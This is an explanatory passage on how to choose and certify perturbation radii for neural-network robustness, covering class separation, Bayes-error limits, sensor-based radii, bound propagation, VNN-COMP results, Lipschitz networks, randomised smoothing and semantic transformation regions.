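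Because class separation is a minimum, a single bad pair can determine it. In SVHN, one image appeared twice with different labels, which alone makes the separation zero, and another image was very noisy. Yang and colleagues removed these three examples out of 73,257 and got a separation of 0.094. They also excluded three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. A tester who finds a very small separation should therefore inspect the closest pair before concluding anything about ε.

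On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 passes the check because it is less than half of 0.737, or 0.3685, but changes within that radius can still alter which digit people see. When Tramèr and colleagues altered test digits by at most 0.3, people read a different digit in 21% of the automated attempts and 26% of the manual ones. The classifier in the theorem would keep the original label within 0.3 of every training image. If the same holds for training images as for those test images, the classifier would be wrong somewhere in the ball around at least a fifth of them.

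The theorem is still correct, because its classes contain only the images in the data set, which do not include the altered digits. If someone added an altered digit that people read as a 5 and that lies within 0.3 of a 3, the class separation would drop from 0.737 to at most 0.3, and the largest radius the theorem supports from 0.3685 to at most 0.15.

Adding data can only reduce the smallest distance between classes, so the separation measured in a sample is an upper limit on the true separation. It can therefore show that a radius is too large, provided the labels of the closest pair are right, but not that a radius is safe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not cover the full distribution of images, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. That is a good reason to expect high accuracy on ordinary test images, but it is less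 helpful for a proof over the whole ball, where one rare image is enough to make the required label wrong.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, nevertheless set their test radius to exactly half the class separation. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.105882, or 27/255, more than three times the benchmark value. They add random noise, spread evenly over the ball, to the test images and compute

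(accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise.

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores −0.1. Siedel and colleagues interpret a negative score as an avoidable loss, because the theorem guarantees that a classifier without that loss exists. The method needs no prior knowledge of which corruptions occur, so the radius is unrelated to them.

Half the separation is easier to defend as a radius for random-noise tests than for proofs, because random noise will almost never turn a 3 into the one nearby picture that looks like a 5, so such pictures barely affect the score. However, this radius did not predict the best amount of training noise. On a two-dimensional data set with a half-separation of 0.004, the classifier trained with noise up to 0.007 was the most accurate, even on unaltered data. On CIFAR-10, the best training noise for unaltered images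 was 0.01, about a tenth of the half-separation.

### When the classes overlap

Separation assumes that each input has one certain label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, consider tasks where it may not. One of their examples is a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier on such a task, which always chooses the most likely label:

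Bayes error = the average over inputs x of 1 − max p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the probability that x has label k, and the maximum is over all labels. Zhang and Sun show that requiring constant predictions adds to this unavoidable error, and that the addition grows with ε.

A made-up task illustrates why. The inputs are positions on a line, and two classes are equally common. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and class B evenly from 8 to 18. A fifth of all inputs lie between 8 and 10, where both labels are equally likely. Even the best classifier gets half of those wrong, so the Bayes error is 10%.

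Suppose the prediction must also stay constant within ε = 1. Any useful classifier must switch from A to B somewhere, and every input within 1 of the switch fails. If the switch is at 9, the inputs between 8 and 10 fail. The classifier passes on the other 80%, and no other classifier does better. Some inputs can fail even if the classes don't overlap. If A covered 0 to 9 and B covered 9 to 18, the Bayes error would be zero, but one input in nine would still lie within 1 of the switch. The theorem about separation implies that a gap of 2ε between the classes removes this loss.

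To compute a limit for real data, Zhang and Sun spread the label of each input evenly over its ball, which blurs the classes into each other. In the blurred distribution, q(x) is the density of inputs at x and q(k | x) is the probability of label k there. K is the set of inputs within ε of a place where the most likely label changes. Their limit on certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a verifier can prove that the correct label holds throughout the ball, is 1 − ζ, where

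ζ = ∫ over K of q(x) dx + ∫ outside K of (1 − max q(k | x)) q(x) dx.

The integral over K is the share of inputs that are too close to a switch. The other integral is the share of inputs that lie elsewhere and have the less likely label. For the overlapping classes on the line, these shares are 17.5% and 2.5%, which leaves the same 80% limit as the direct calculation.

Zhang and Sun use Moons, a data set of two crescent-shaped clouds of points in a plane, as an example. The distribution of the points is known exactly, so the calculation doesn't need to estimate it. The Bayes error is 8.54%, so no classifier can exceed 91.46% accuracy, and an ordinary small network reached 91.23%. For an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.15, the formula gives ζ = 14.28% and a limit of 85.72%. A network trained specifically for certification reached 84.24%, which leaves little to gain from better training.

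For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the limit is 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best method in 2023. This limit is hard to reconcile with the class separation of 54/255, which is 27 times that ε. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information when a camera takes and compresses them, and that human annotators did not agree on a single label for more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. That disagreement is real, but it does not determine the limit. To get a distribution, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which spreads probability around each image. This can create overlap between classes whose images are far apart, and it is unreliable with 3,072 numbers per image.

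Results from attacks also cast doubt on this limit. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, a radius four times as large, where the limit should be even lower. Attacks can miss failures, so this result does not strictly refute the limit.

The formula can also overstate the loss when the classes are separate. If A covers 0 to 8 and B covers 10 to 18, a network that switches from A to B at 9 loses no certified accuracy at ε = 1, but the formula gives a loss of about 3%. This is because it counts blurred inputs in the gap between the classes as if they were data. These problems don't undermine the general argument that, where labels are uncertain or classes nearly touch, a larger radius makes perfect certified accuracy impossible for any network.

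### Taking the radius from the sensor

The methods so far concern the upper limit on ε. An engineer can choose the lower limit by asking how far a measurement may be from the true value. This works well for control systems, because their inputs are often physical quantities with known units.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) studied networks modelled on the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu. The method divides the possible positions of an intruding aircraft into cells, uses a verifier to find every advisory the network could give within each cell, and then follows all the ways the encounter could develop. It proved the systems safe, assuming exact position measurements and stated limits on how the aircraft move and the pilots respond.

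The researchers then allowed for position errors of up to 5% by widening each cell by 5% of the distance to the intruder. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, this adds 500 feet on each side. With the wider cells, the proof failed. In many of them the network could advise both a strong left turn and a strong right turn, so it might keep reversing its advice until the aircraft nearly collided. The verifier also took about a hundred times longer. The result shows that a safety proof for exact measurements may not hold for the measurements the aircraft would have. It does not prove that a collision would happen, because the method includes sequences of errors that may never occur. The example also gives a physical reason for varying the radius between inputs, since the same percentage error covers more distance when the intruder is farther away.

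An engineer can also start from the error that the rest of the system tolerates. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) examined an adaptive cruise control system that uses a network to estimate the distance to another vehicle from an image. An analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is within 0.14 of the true distance. The network's ordinary error and the error from image perturbations totaled at most 0.1298, so the system was safe for the perturbations considered. The controller analysis justifies the 0.14 limit, but the size of the image perturbation is still an assumption.

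*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) calculates the size of the region instead of choosing it in advance. The verifier finds the largest input error the network can tolerate without changing its prediction, and the sensors must then keep their error within that limit. The engineers who choose the sensors and those who design the network can work separately, as long as both use the same limit.

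Sensor noise often has no sharp maximum, so it is awkward to turn into a radius. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) verified a network that estimates an aircraft's remaining fuel. It bounded the noise at three standard deviations and reported that this covered 96.81% of the error distribution. A single normally distributed error stays within three standard deviations 99.73% of the time, and the reported figure matches the probability that twelve independent errors all do so (0.9973¹² ≈ 0.9681).

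The share of noisy inputs that a region of fixed radius covers falls quickly as the number of input values grows. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image had independent normal noise, only about one noisy image in 4,000 would have every number within three standard deviations of its original value. Covering 96.81% of the noisy images would take a radius of about 4.4 standard deviations. A radius that is large enough for a fuel gauge can therefore be far too small for a camera, even if each reading is equally noisy.

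Some studies of control systems choose noise levels without using a sensor specification. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the readings of a simulated car's lidar, a laser distance sensor. In most of their tests, violations of the safety conditions became more common at first and then rarer, because the car often stayed still under heavy noise. In one test, the car violated the condition in 11% of runs at a low to middling noise level. Testing a range of noise levels shows where the agent is weakest, but without a sensor specification it does not show which level a real car would meet. A test at only the highest noise level can also miss the worst behaviour. A norm ball avoids this problem because a larger ball contains the smaller ones.

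*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) made the radius a controller setting that determines how much observation error the controller allows for when it acts. In simulations of a vehicle among pedestrians, increasing the radius reduced collisions under both random noise and adversarial attacks.

### Different radii for different inputs

A single radius for all inputs is usually wrong for some of them. Katz and colleagues pointed out that the prediction should stay constant under large changes to an input far from any other class, but that a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input near the border between two classes.

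Katz and colleagues proposed replacing the requirement that the label stay the same with a limit on how much the network's confidence in each label may change. An input near a border between labels can then pass even if its top label changes, provided no confidence changes by more than the limit. They tested this on one of the ACAS Xu networks at five arbitrary inputs with a radius of 0.018. Three inputs passed with a limit of 0.01, four with 0.02 and all five with 0.03. This definition makes the radius less critical near borders, but it adds a second number to choose. They called the choice of both numbers an open problem and suggested that automatic methods for choosing them should take the distribution of the training data into account.

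The tester can also use class separation to give each data point its own radius, equal to half the distance to its nearest neighbour of another class. The balls of two points from different classes still cannot overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between them. Points far from other classes get larger balls than they would if every point used half the smallest such distance in the data set. However, the MNIST result also applies here, because the nearest picture of another class may not be in the data set.

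The tester can also measure each input's critical ε, the largest radius at which the prediction is provably constant, instead of choosing ε. Katz and colleagues noted that a binary search finds it. This works because a prediction proved constant at one radius is constant at every smaller one, and an adversarial example found at one radius is also in every larger ball.

Bosman and colleagues carried out this search for 12 MNIST networks that verification researchers often use. For each network, they used the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each image they searched 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, with a time limit of one hour per verifier run. If the verifier proved an image safe at 0.003 and found an adversarial example at 0.005, they recorded 0.003. They did two verifier runs at once, so that the result of one could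 make the other unnecessary. Each image took an average of about 12 runs and three and a half hours of processor time.

The results show that testing at a single ε can favor a network that is less robust at a larger ε. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its training images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on only 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. In such a distribution, most images have fairly small critical values and a few have much larger ones. If this pattern were reliable, a tester could estimate robust accuracy at many radii from a modest sample of images. The evidence is limited, because a statistical test on at most 100 images per network can easily miss a departure from the pattern, and most of the networks that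 Bosman and colleagues trained against attacks did not follow it. They found no significant difference between training and test images.

Critical ε depends on the network as well as the image, so an image with a high critical ε on one network can have a low one on another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε for each network and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, and for one pair of networks it was only 0.13.

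Critical ε cannot serve as the required radius because it measures how large a perturbation the network withstands, while ε\*(x) marks where the true label changes. A critical ε above ε\*(x) means an invariance failure, in which the network keeps its prediction after the true label has changed. Someone still has to decide how much robustness each input needs, but with the whole distribution of critical ε values, they can decide after the measurements and revise the decision without repeating them.

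*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends using attacks to plot a similar curve, which shows the fraction of inputs that remain correctly classified as the permitted perturbation grows. For each input, researchers search for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. An attack may miss a smaller one, so its curve can be too optimistic, while a verifier that runs out of time gives one that is too pessimistic, and the true curve lies between the two.

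The gap between the two can be wide for larger networks. On one CIFAR-10 network design, Bosman and colleagues' verifier returned no answer at any radius for 30% of the test images when the network was trained ordinarily, and for 51% and 62% when it was trained with two kinds of adversarial training.

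## What does a proof over a hard-boundary region show, and what limits it?

A norm ball is a hard-boundary region, meaning that every input inside it counts fully and no input outside it counts. Certification is a proof that such a region contains no adversarial example. Unlike a failed attack, a proof covers every input in the ball, so no later attack within the ball can succeed.

The proof applies to one network, one data point and one region. New inputs will usually lie outside that region, even if they are simple images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports that the smallest ℓ∞ distance from any MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour was 0.33, much larger than the usual ε.

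### Pushing a box through a network

A verifier calculates with ranges of values instead of individual inputs. A made-up network with two inputs shows how. It has two hidden units, which use the common function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), and it outputs a class margin m:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The margin m is the score of class A minus the score of class B, so the network predicts A when m is positive. At the data point (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and m = 1. The prediction is constant on the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around this point if m stays positive throughout the ball.

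The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, layer by layer. For ε = 0.2:

1. x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does x₁ − x₂.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. m is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which proves that the prediction is constant.

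For any ε up to 0.5, the same steps give a lower bound of 1 − 4ε, which is positive only if ε is below 0.25. At ε = 0.4 the bound is −0.6, so the method cannot rule out a change of label and returns "unknown".

The prediction is in fact constant at ε = 0.4. For any ε below 0.5, both sums stay positive, so ReLU changes nothing and x₂ cancels out, leaving m = 2x₁ − 1. The lowest value of x₁ is 1 − ε, so the lowest margin is 1 − 2ε, which is positive. The interval method fails to prove this because it bounds the two hidden units separately. At ε = 0.4, h₁ reaches its minimum only when x₂ is −0.4, and h₂ only when x₂ is +0.4. No input minimizes both, but the interval method adds the two minimums.

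| ε | Interval lower bound on m | True lowest m | Interval answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | verified | verified |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | unknown | verified |
| 0.6 | −1 | −0.2 | unknown | violated |

At ε = 0.6, the input (0.4, 0) gives m = −0.2 and is an adversarial example. The interval method also returns "unknown" here, so that answer is not evidence for or against robustness.

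### Tighter bounds and splitting

Linear bound propagation reduces this looseness by keeping a formula in x₁ and x₂ for each unit instead of two numbers. In the example, the formulas for h₁ and h₂ add up to 2x₁, so the method proves the prediction constant for every ε below 0.5 in a single pass.

Linear bounds become loose when a hidden unit is unstable, meaning its input can be either negative or positive. ReLU is flat for negative inputs and sloping for positive ones, so no single straight line fits, and the verifier encloses the bend between an upper and a lower line. If the unit's input ranges from −r to r, the upper line is r/2 too high at zero. A larger ε widens these ranges and makes more units unstable, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that methods relying on such approximations therefore fail more often on deeper networks and larger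 balls.

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the region and bound each piece separately, which is called branch and bound. Suppose it cuts the example's ball at ε = 0.4 into eight strips, each covering a range of 0.1 in x₂, and applies the interval method to each strip. In the strip from 0 to 0.1, h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ at least 0.5, so m is at least 0.1. The other strips give the same bound, which proves that the prediction is constant on the whole ball.

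The number of strips the proof needs grows quickly as ε approaches the point where the prediction changes. Each strip must be narrower than 1 − 2ε, so the proof needs at least two equal strips at ε = 0.3, five at ε = 0.4 and 50 at ε = 0.49.

Splitting the inputs is impractical for a photograph with 3,072 numbers, because halving each number's range once creates 2 to the power 3,072 boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers usually split on the unstable units instead, treating negative and positive inputs to each unit as separate cases. The unit outputs zero in the first case and its input unchanged in the second, so neither case needs an approximation. But 20 unstable units can still produce more than a million combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and all known methods for NP-complete problems take exponential time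 in the worst case.

Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either "verified" or "violated", and it includes a counterexample with "violated". An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. A time limit makes this difference smaller, because a complete verifier that runs out of time also returns no answer.

### What current tools can prove

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the best evidence of what verifiers can do. Kaulen and colleagues report that αβ-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that αβ-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples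 to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

The 2026 competition also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it found 38 of αβ-CROWN's 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 properties, compared with αβ-CROWN's 139. Splitting therefore made much more difference to proving properties than to finding counterexamples.

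The table shows αβ-CROWN's 2026 results on six of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Verified | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
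| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGG16, though some of those problems let only a single pixel change. It left more than a third of the vision transformer problems unsolved, even though those networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers use more complicated nonlinear functions than ReLU, which are harder to enclose between straight lines.

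The share solved also depends on which problems the benchmark's proposers chose. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that a basic linear-bound method could already verify. For the transformers, they also left out images for which an attack had found a counterexample. These choices help the benchmarks separate strong tools from weak ones, but we can't use the results to estimate what share of ordinary photographs a tool could certify.

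### How provability shapes the region

Verifiers work most naturally with boxes, because the lowest and highest values of a linear formula over a box are easy to compute. The competition's original file format described regions as boxes or combinations of boxes. A 2026 version also allows linear constraints involving several inputs and some nonlinear operations. To test a region of another shape, a tester often has to enclose it in a box or add the transformation that produces it to the network.

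Provability also affects the size of the region. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns robots whose cameras move slightly. Ladner and colleagues give example limits of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees, but a moving robot's camera would shift far more than a hundredth of a millimetre. The transformer benchmark uses ε = 1/255, an eighth of the standard CIFAR-10 radius. The proposers of a set of power-grid networks adjusted the perturbation size and the permitted error according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. Such choices suit a contest between tools, but they provide no evidence about how a network's inputs will change in deployment.

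A tester who wants proofs over a larger ball can train the network to be easier to verify, at a cost in accuracy. One 2026 benchmark drew on networks trained in this way, after its proposer had run αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. These are the four CIFAR-10 networks:

| ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
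| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At radius 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is about half the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached under attack. Failures that the attack missed probably do not explain the whole difference, so anyone who requires a proof must accept a much less accurate network or a smaller ball.

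At 2/255, αβ-CROWN certifies the standard network more often than the wide one, but the unanswered cases mean that the results don't show which network is more robust. If every unanswered case were robust, the standard network's score would rise to 72.62% and the wide network's to 74.61%, which would reverse their order.

The networks trained for the larger radius had fewer unanswered cases, even though a fixed network's bounds get looser as ε grows. This is probably because training for certification at 8/255 constrains a network more strongly, which tightens its bounds.

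### When the proof itself may be wrong

A verifier can contain errors. VNN-COMP accepts a claim of "verified" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while αβ-CROWN proved only 123. Among ACT's other results, the organisers marked ten as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. ACT's 200 proofs may be sound, but the benchmark is a poor test of their soundness because its proposers had removed most of the images with counterexamples.

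Other benchmarks contain deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. On one of them, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for eight answers and αβ-CROWN for one. Ladner and colleagues propose that future tools produce proofs that other programs can check.

Most verification theory assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so earlier verification competitions allowed a counterexample to lie slightly outside the specified region. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just beyond the boundary. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers allow a small tolerance only in the network's output.

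### Building the bound into the network

Designers can avoid the search by limiting how fast a network's output changes. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. In the two-input example, the margin has a constant of 2 under ℓ∞. The margin is 1 at the original input, so it cannot reach zero until the input has moved by at least 0.5, which matches the exact answer.

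Finding the smallest valid constant for a large network is hard, but multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick upper limit. In the example, the hidden layer and the final sum each have a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the guaranteed radius is only 0.25. Interval bounds gave the same radius because both methods treat the layers separately and miss the cancellation of x₂.

Lipschitz-bounded networks reduce this problem by design. Most keep every layer's constant at 1, often by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of ten years of this work, give the resulting certificate. For ℓ2 distance, the prediction is constant within a radius of

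(highest class score − second-highest class score) / (√2 · L).

A single run of the network gives both scores, so computing the certificate takes almost no extra work. The tester does not have to choose ε in advance, because the formula returns a radius for each input. The nearest change of label is at least that far from the input and may be farther.

A large gap between a network's two highest scores does not guarantee a stable prediction unless its Lipschitz constant L is bounded. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap vanished within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

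This design limits which networks a tester can use. Training has to enlarge the score gaps, or the certified radii will be valid but tiny. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Substitutes exist, but according to the review, no transformer is known to have been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. Underestimating L also makes the certified radius too large. Researchers who checked one published certifier found flaws that let it report 98.42% of MNIST test images as certified at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

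### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it also works for networks that are too large or complicated for a verifier. It replaces the network's prediction with a vote over noisy copies of the input:

1. Make many copies of the input x, adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number.
2. Run the network on each copy and count the labels.
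3. Predict the label with the most votes. This procedure is the smoothed classifier.
4. From the count, calculate p, a statistical lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy receives that label.
5. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within an ℓ2 distance of R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, giving 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 1.28 for 0.9. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this kind of radius in 2019. Brau and colleagues restate it using the probabilities of the two most likely labels. The simpler formula used here, σΦ⁻¹(p), assumes that the second label receives all the remaining probability.

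The review uses the Lipschitz idea again to explain why the formula works. Let s(x) be the true probability that a noisy copy of x receives the winning label. For any original network, Φ⁻¹(s(x)) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of ℓ2 distance. In the example, this value starts at 1.28 or more, and the label keeps its majority until the value reaches 0. An attacker must therefore move the input by at least 1.28σ, or 0.32, to change the smoothed prediction.

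The certified region is a hard ℓ2 ball, so the guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than 0.32, including the worst an attacker could choose. The noise does not represent the perturbations the tester expects. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 13.9, more than 40 times the certified radius, so almost none of the noisy copies lie inside the ball.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still change its prediction inside the ball, so keeping the guarantee in use requires taking the vote for every new input, which means running the network many times. There is also a small chance that the sample overstates p, which may make the certificate wrong. The tester sets the limit on that chance and can reduce it by drawing more copies.

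Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. An ℓ2 ball that encloses the standard ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image needs a radius of 1.74, so this certificate could not cover it. A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise and lowers ordinary accuracy.

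Earlier theoretical work showed that, for several kinds of noise, the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the number of input values grows. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues that this is partly due to how researchers calculate certificates. The standard calculation uses only the vote at one noise level, so it has to allow for the worst network that could have produced that vote. The paper proves that using votes at several noise levels can bring the certificate as close as desired to the best possible one for a given smoothed classifier.

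The paper also tested whether the standard calculation gives smaller certificates than necessary on real networks. For uniform noise in a ball, the standard certificate can be the best possible only if the winning label's share of the vote falls as the noise increases. On CIFAR-10, the share rose for about 41% of images, so their certificates could have been larger. These larger certificates may be hard to obtain in practice, because the number of noise levels needed for the general proof grows exponentially with the number of input values.

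### The same training recipe, different certificates

A certificate applies only to one trained network, and retraining can change the result substantially. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran αβ-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in small greyscale images of Mars, stopping training at 84% accuracy.

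| Data set | ε | Mean share of images certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points for the MNIST networks and 0.198 for the frost networks, so accuracy was almost no help in predicting these differences.

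Le and Cao compared the variation with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, less than the highest standard deviation on either data set. Variation this large is a good reason to train several networks before declaring one method better than another. The 11 results may still hold, because those papers studied methods designed to produce certifiable networks, which may vary less than the ordinarily trained networks Le and Cao used.

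They also tested whether networks that did well on one set of images did well on another, by comparing results on the first 50 images with results on the last 50. The correlation between the two halves was at least 0.966 at every radius on MNIST, but ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 on the frost images. The low values are weak evidence that good results fail to carry over, because with only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8.

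Much of the size of the MNIST variation comes from the choice of ε. Le and Cao chose radii at which the share of certified images was falling from high to low. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share dropped by 59 points, or about 30 points per 0.001. If two networks' shares fell at that rate, but one network withstood perturbations only 0.001 larger, their scores at ε = 0.007 would differ by about 30 points. At a much smaller or larger radius, their scores would be nearly equal, because the verifier would certify almost all of the images or almost none.

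## Which shapes match the changes that occur in the world?

A norm ball contains mostly unrealistic changes and excludes many that occur in the world. For example, rotating a 32-by-32 photograph by two degrees about its centre shifts the middle of the top row, 15.5 pixels from the centre, sideways by about 0.54 pixels. If a vertical edge between black and white runs through that spot, a pixel beside it can change by about 0.54. This is 17 times the standard limit of 8/255, so that pixel alone puts the rotated picture outside the ball. Enlarging the ball to include the rotation doesn't help, because a ball of radius 0.5 already contains a flat grey square.

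The standard ball can contain up to 17^3,072 images, and at most 17 of them are uniform brightness shifts. In nearly all the others, each pixel changes independently of its neighbours. Sensor noise is somewhat like that, but a tilted camera, a passing cloud or a smeared lens changes whole areas of the image together.

These coordinated changes cause classification errors. In *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), random brightness changes of up to 40% in either direction cut a strong classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 74.4% to 21.8%.

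A geometric region, such as a norm ball, is built from distance alone, while a semantic region is built from changes that have a meaning in the world. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) already accepts any region made of flat-sided pieces, but the paper leaves open how to define a set of images that look similar to the original.

### Regions with one or two physical parameters

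The simplest semantic region replaces the radius with a physical quantity, such as an angle, a brightness shift or an amount of blur. If φ(x, α) is the picture x after a transformation of strength α, the region is

{ φ(x, α) : α lies between a lower and an upper limit }.

The region for rotation is a curve through the space of pictures, not a solid ball. A person can look at a picture turned by −10°, −5°, 5° and 10° and judge whether it still shows a dog, but nobody can inspect a norm ball this way. The tester still has to choose limits on the angle, because a half turn makes a 6 into a 9.

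If the parameter has only a few possible values, the tester can check the network on every one. Moving a picture by up to three whole pixels along each axis gives 49 pictures. Angles and brightness vary continuously, so testing a list of values misses the values in between, and covering those requires a proof.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) used the verifier Marabou to test an airport vision network against noise, brightness and contrast changes. The network was highly sensitive to noise and slightly less vulnerable to the other two, which the researchers found reassuring because outdoor light is unpredictable. Part of this difference may follow from how the regions are defined. If a brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, the noise ball of radius ε contains every brightness shift up to ε, so any network that withstands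 all the noise in the ball also withstands those shifts.

Li and colleagues certify such regions by applying randomised smoothing to the parameter instead of to the pixels. For brightness, it works like this:

1. Shift the brightness of the whole picture by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Repeat this many times and take a vote on the label.
2. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least 90%.
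3. An attacker now shifts the brightness by b before the vote. A fixed shift followed by a random one is the same as a single random shift centred on b, so the attacker has only moved the centre of the distribution.
4. The winning label keeps its majority as long as b is smaller than 1.28τ, by the same formula as for pixel noise.

With τ = 0.2, the certificate covers every brightness shift up to 0.256, or 65 steps out of 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of that size has an ℓ2 length of about 14. Pixel noise with σ = 0.25 could certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 0.95 from 100,000 noisy copies. The brightness certificate allows a much larger change because it covers only one direction.

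Step 3 works only if two transformations in a row equal one transformation of the same kind. Li and colleagues call these transformations resolvable. Brightness shifts qualify because they add up, and so do Gaussian blurs if we measure their strength by the squared radius. In real cameras, brightness shifts can fail to add up because pixel values are capped. If the cap is 1, a pixel at 0.9 that brightens by 0.2 stops at 1, and darkening it by 0.2 then gives 0.8 instead of 0.9.

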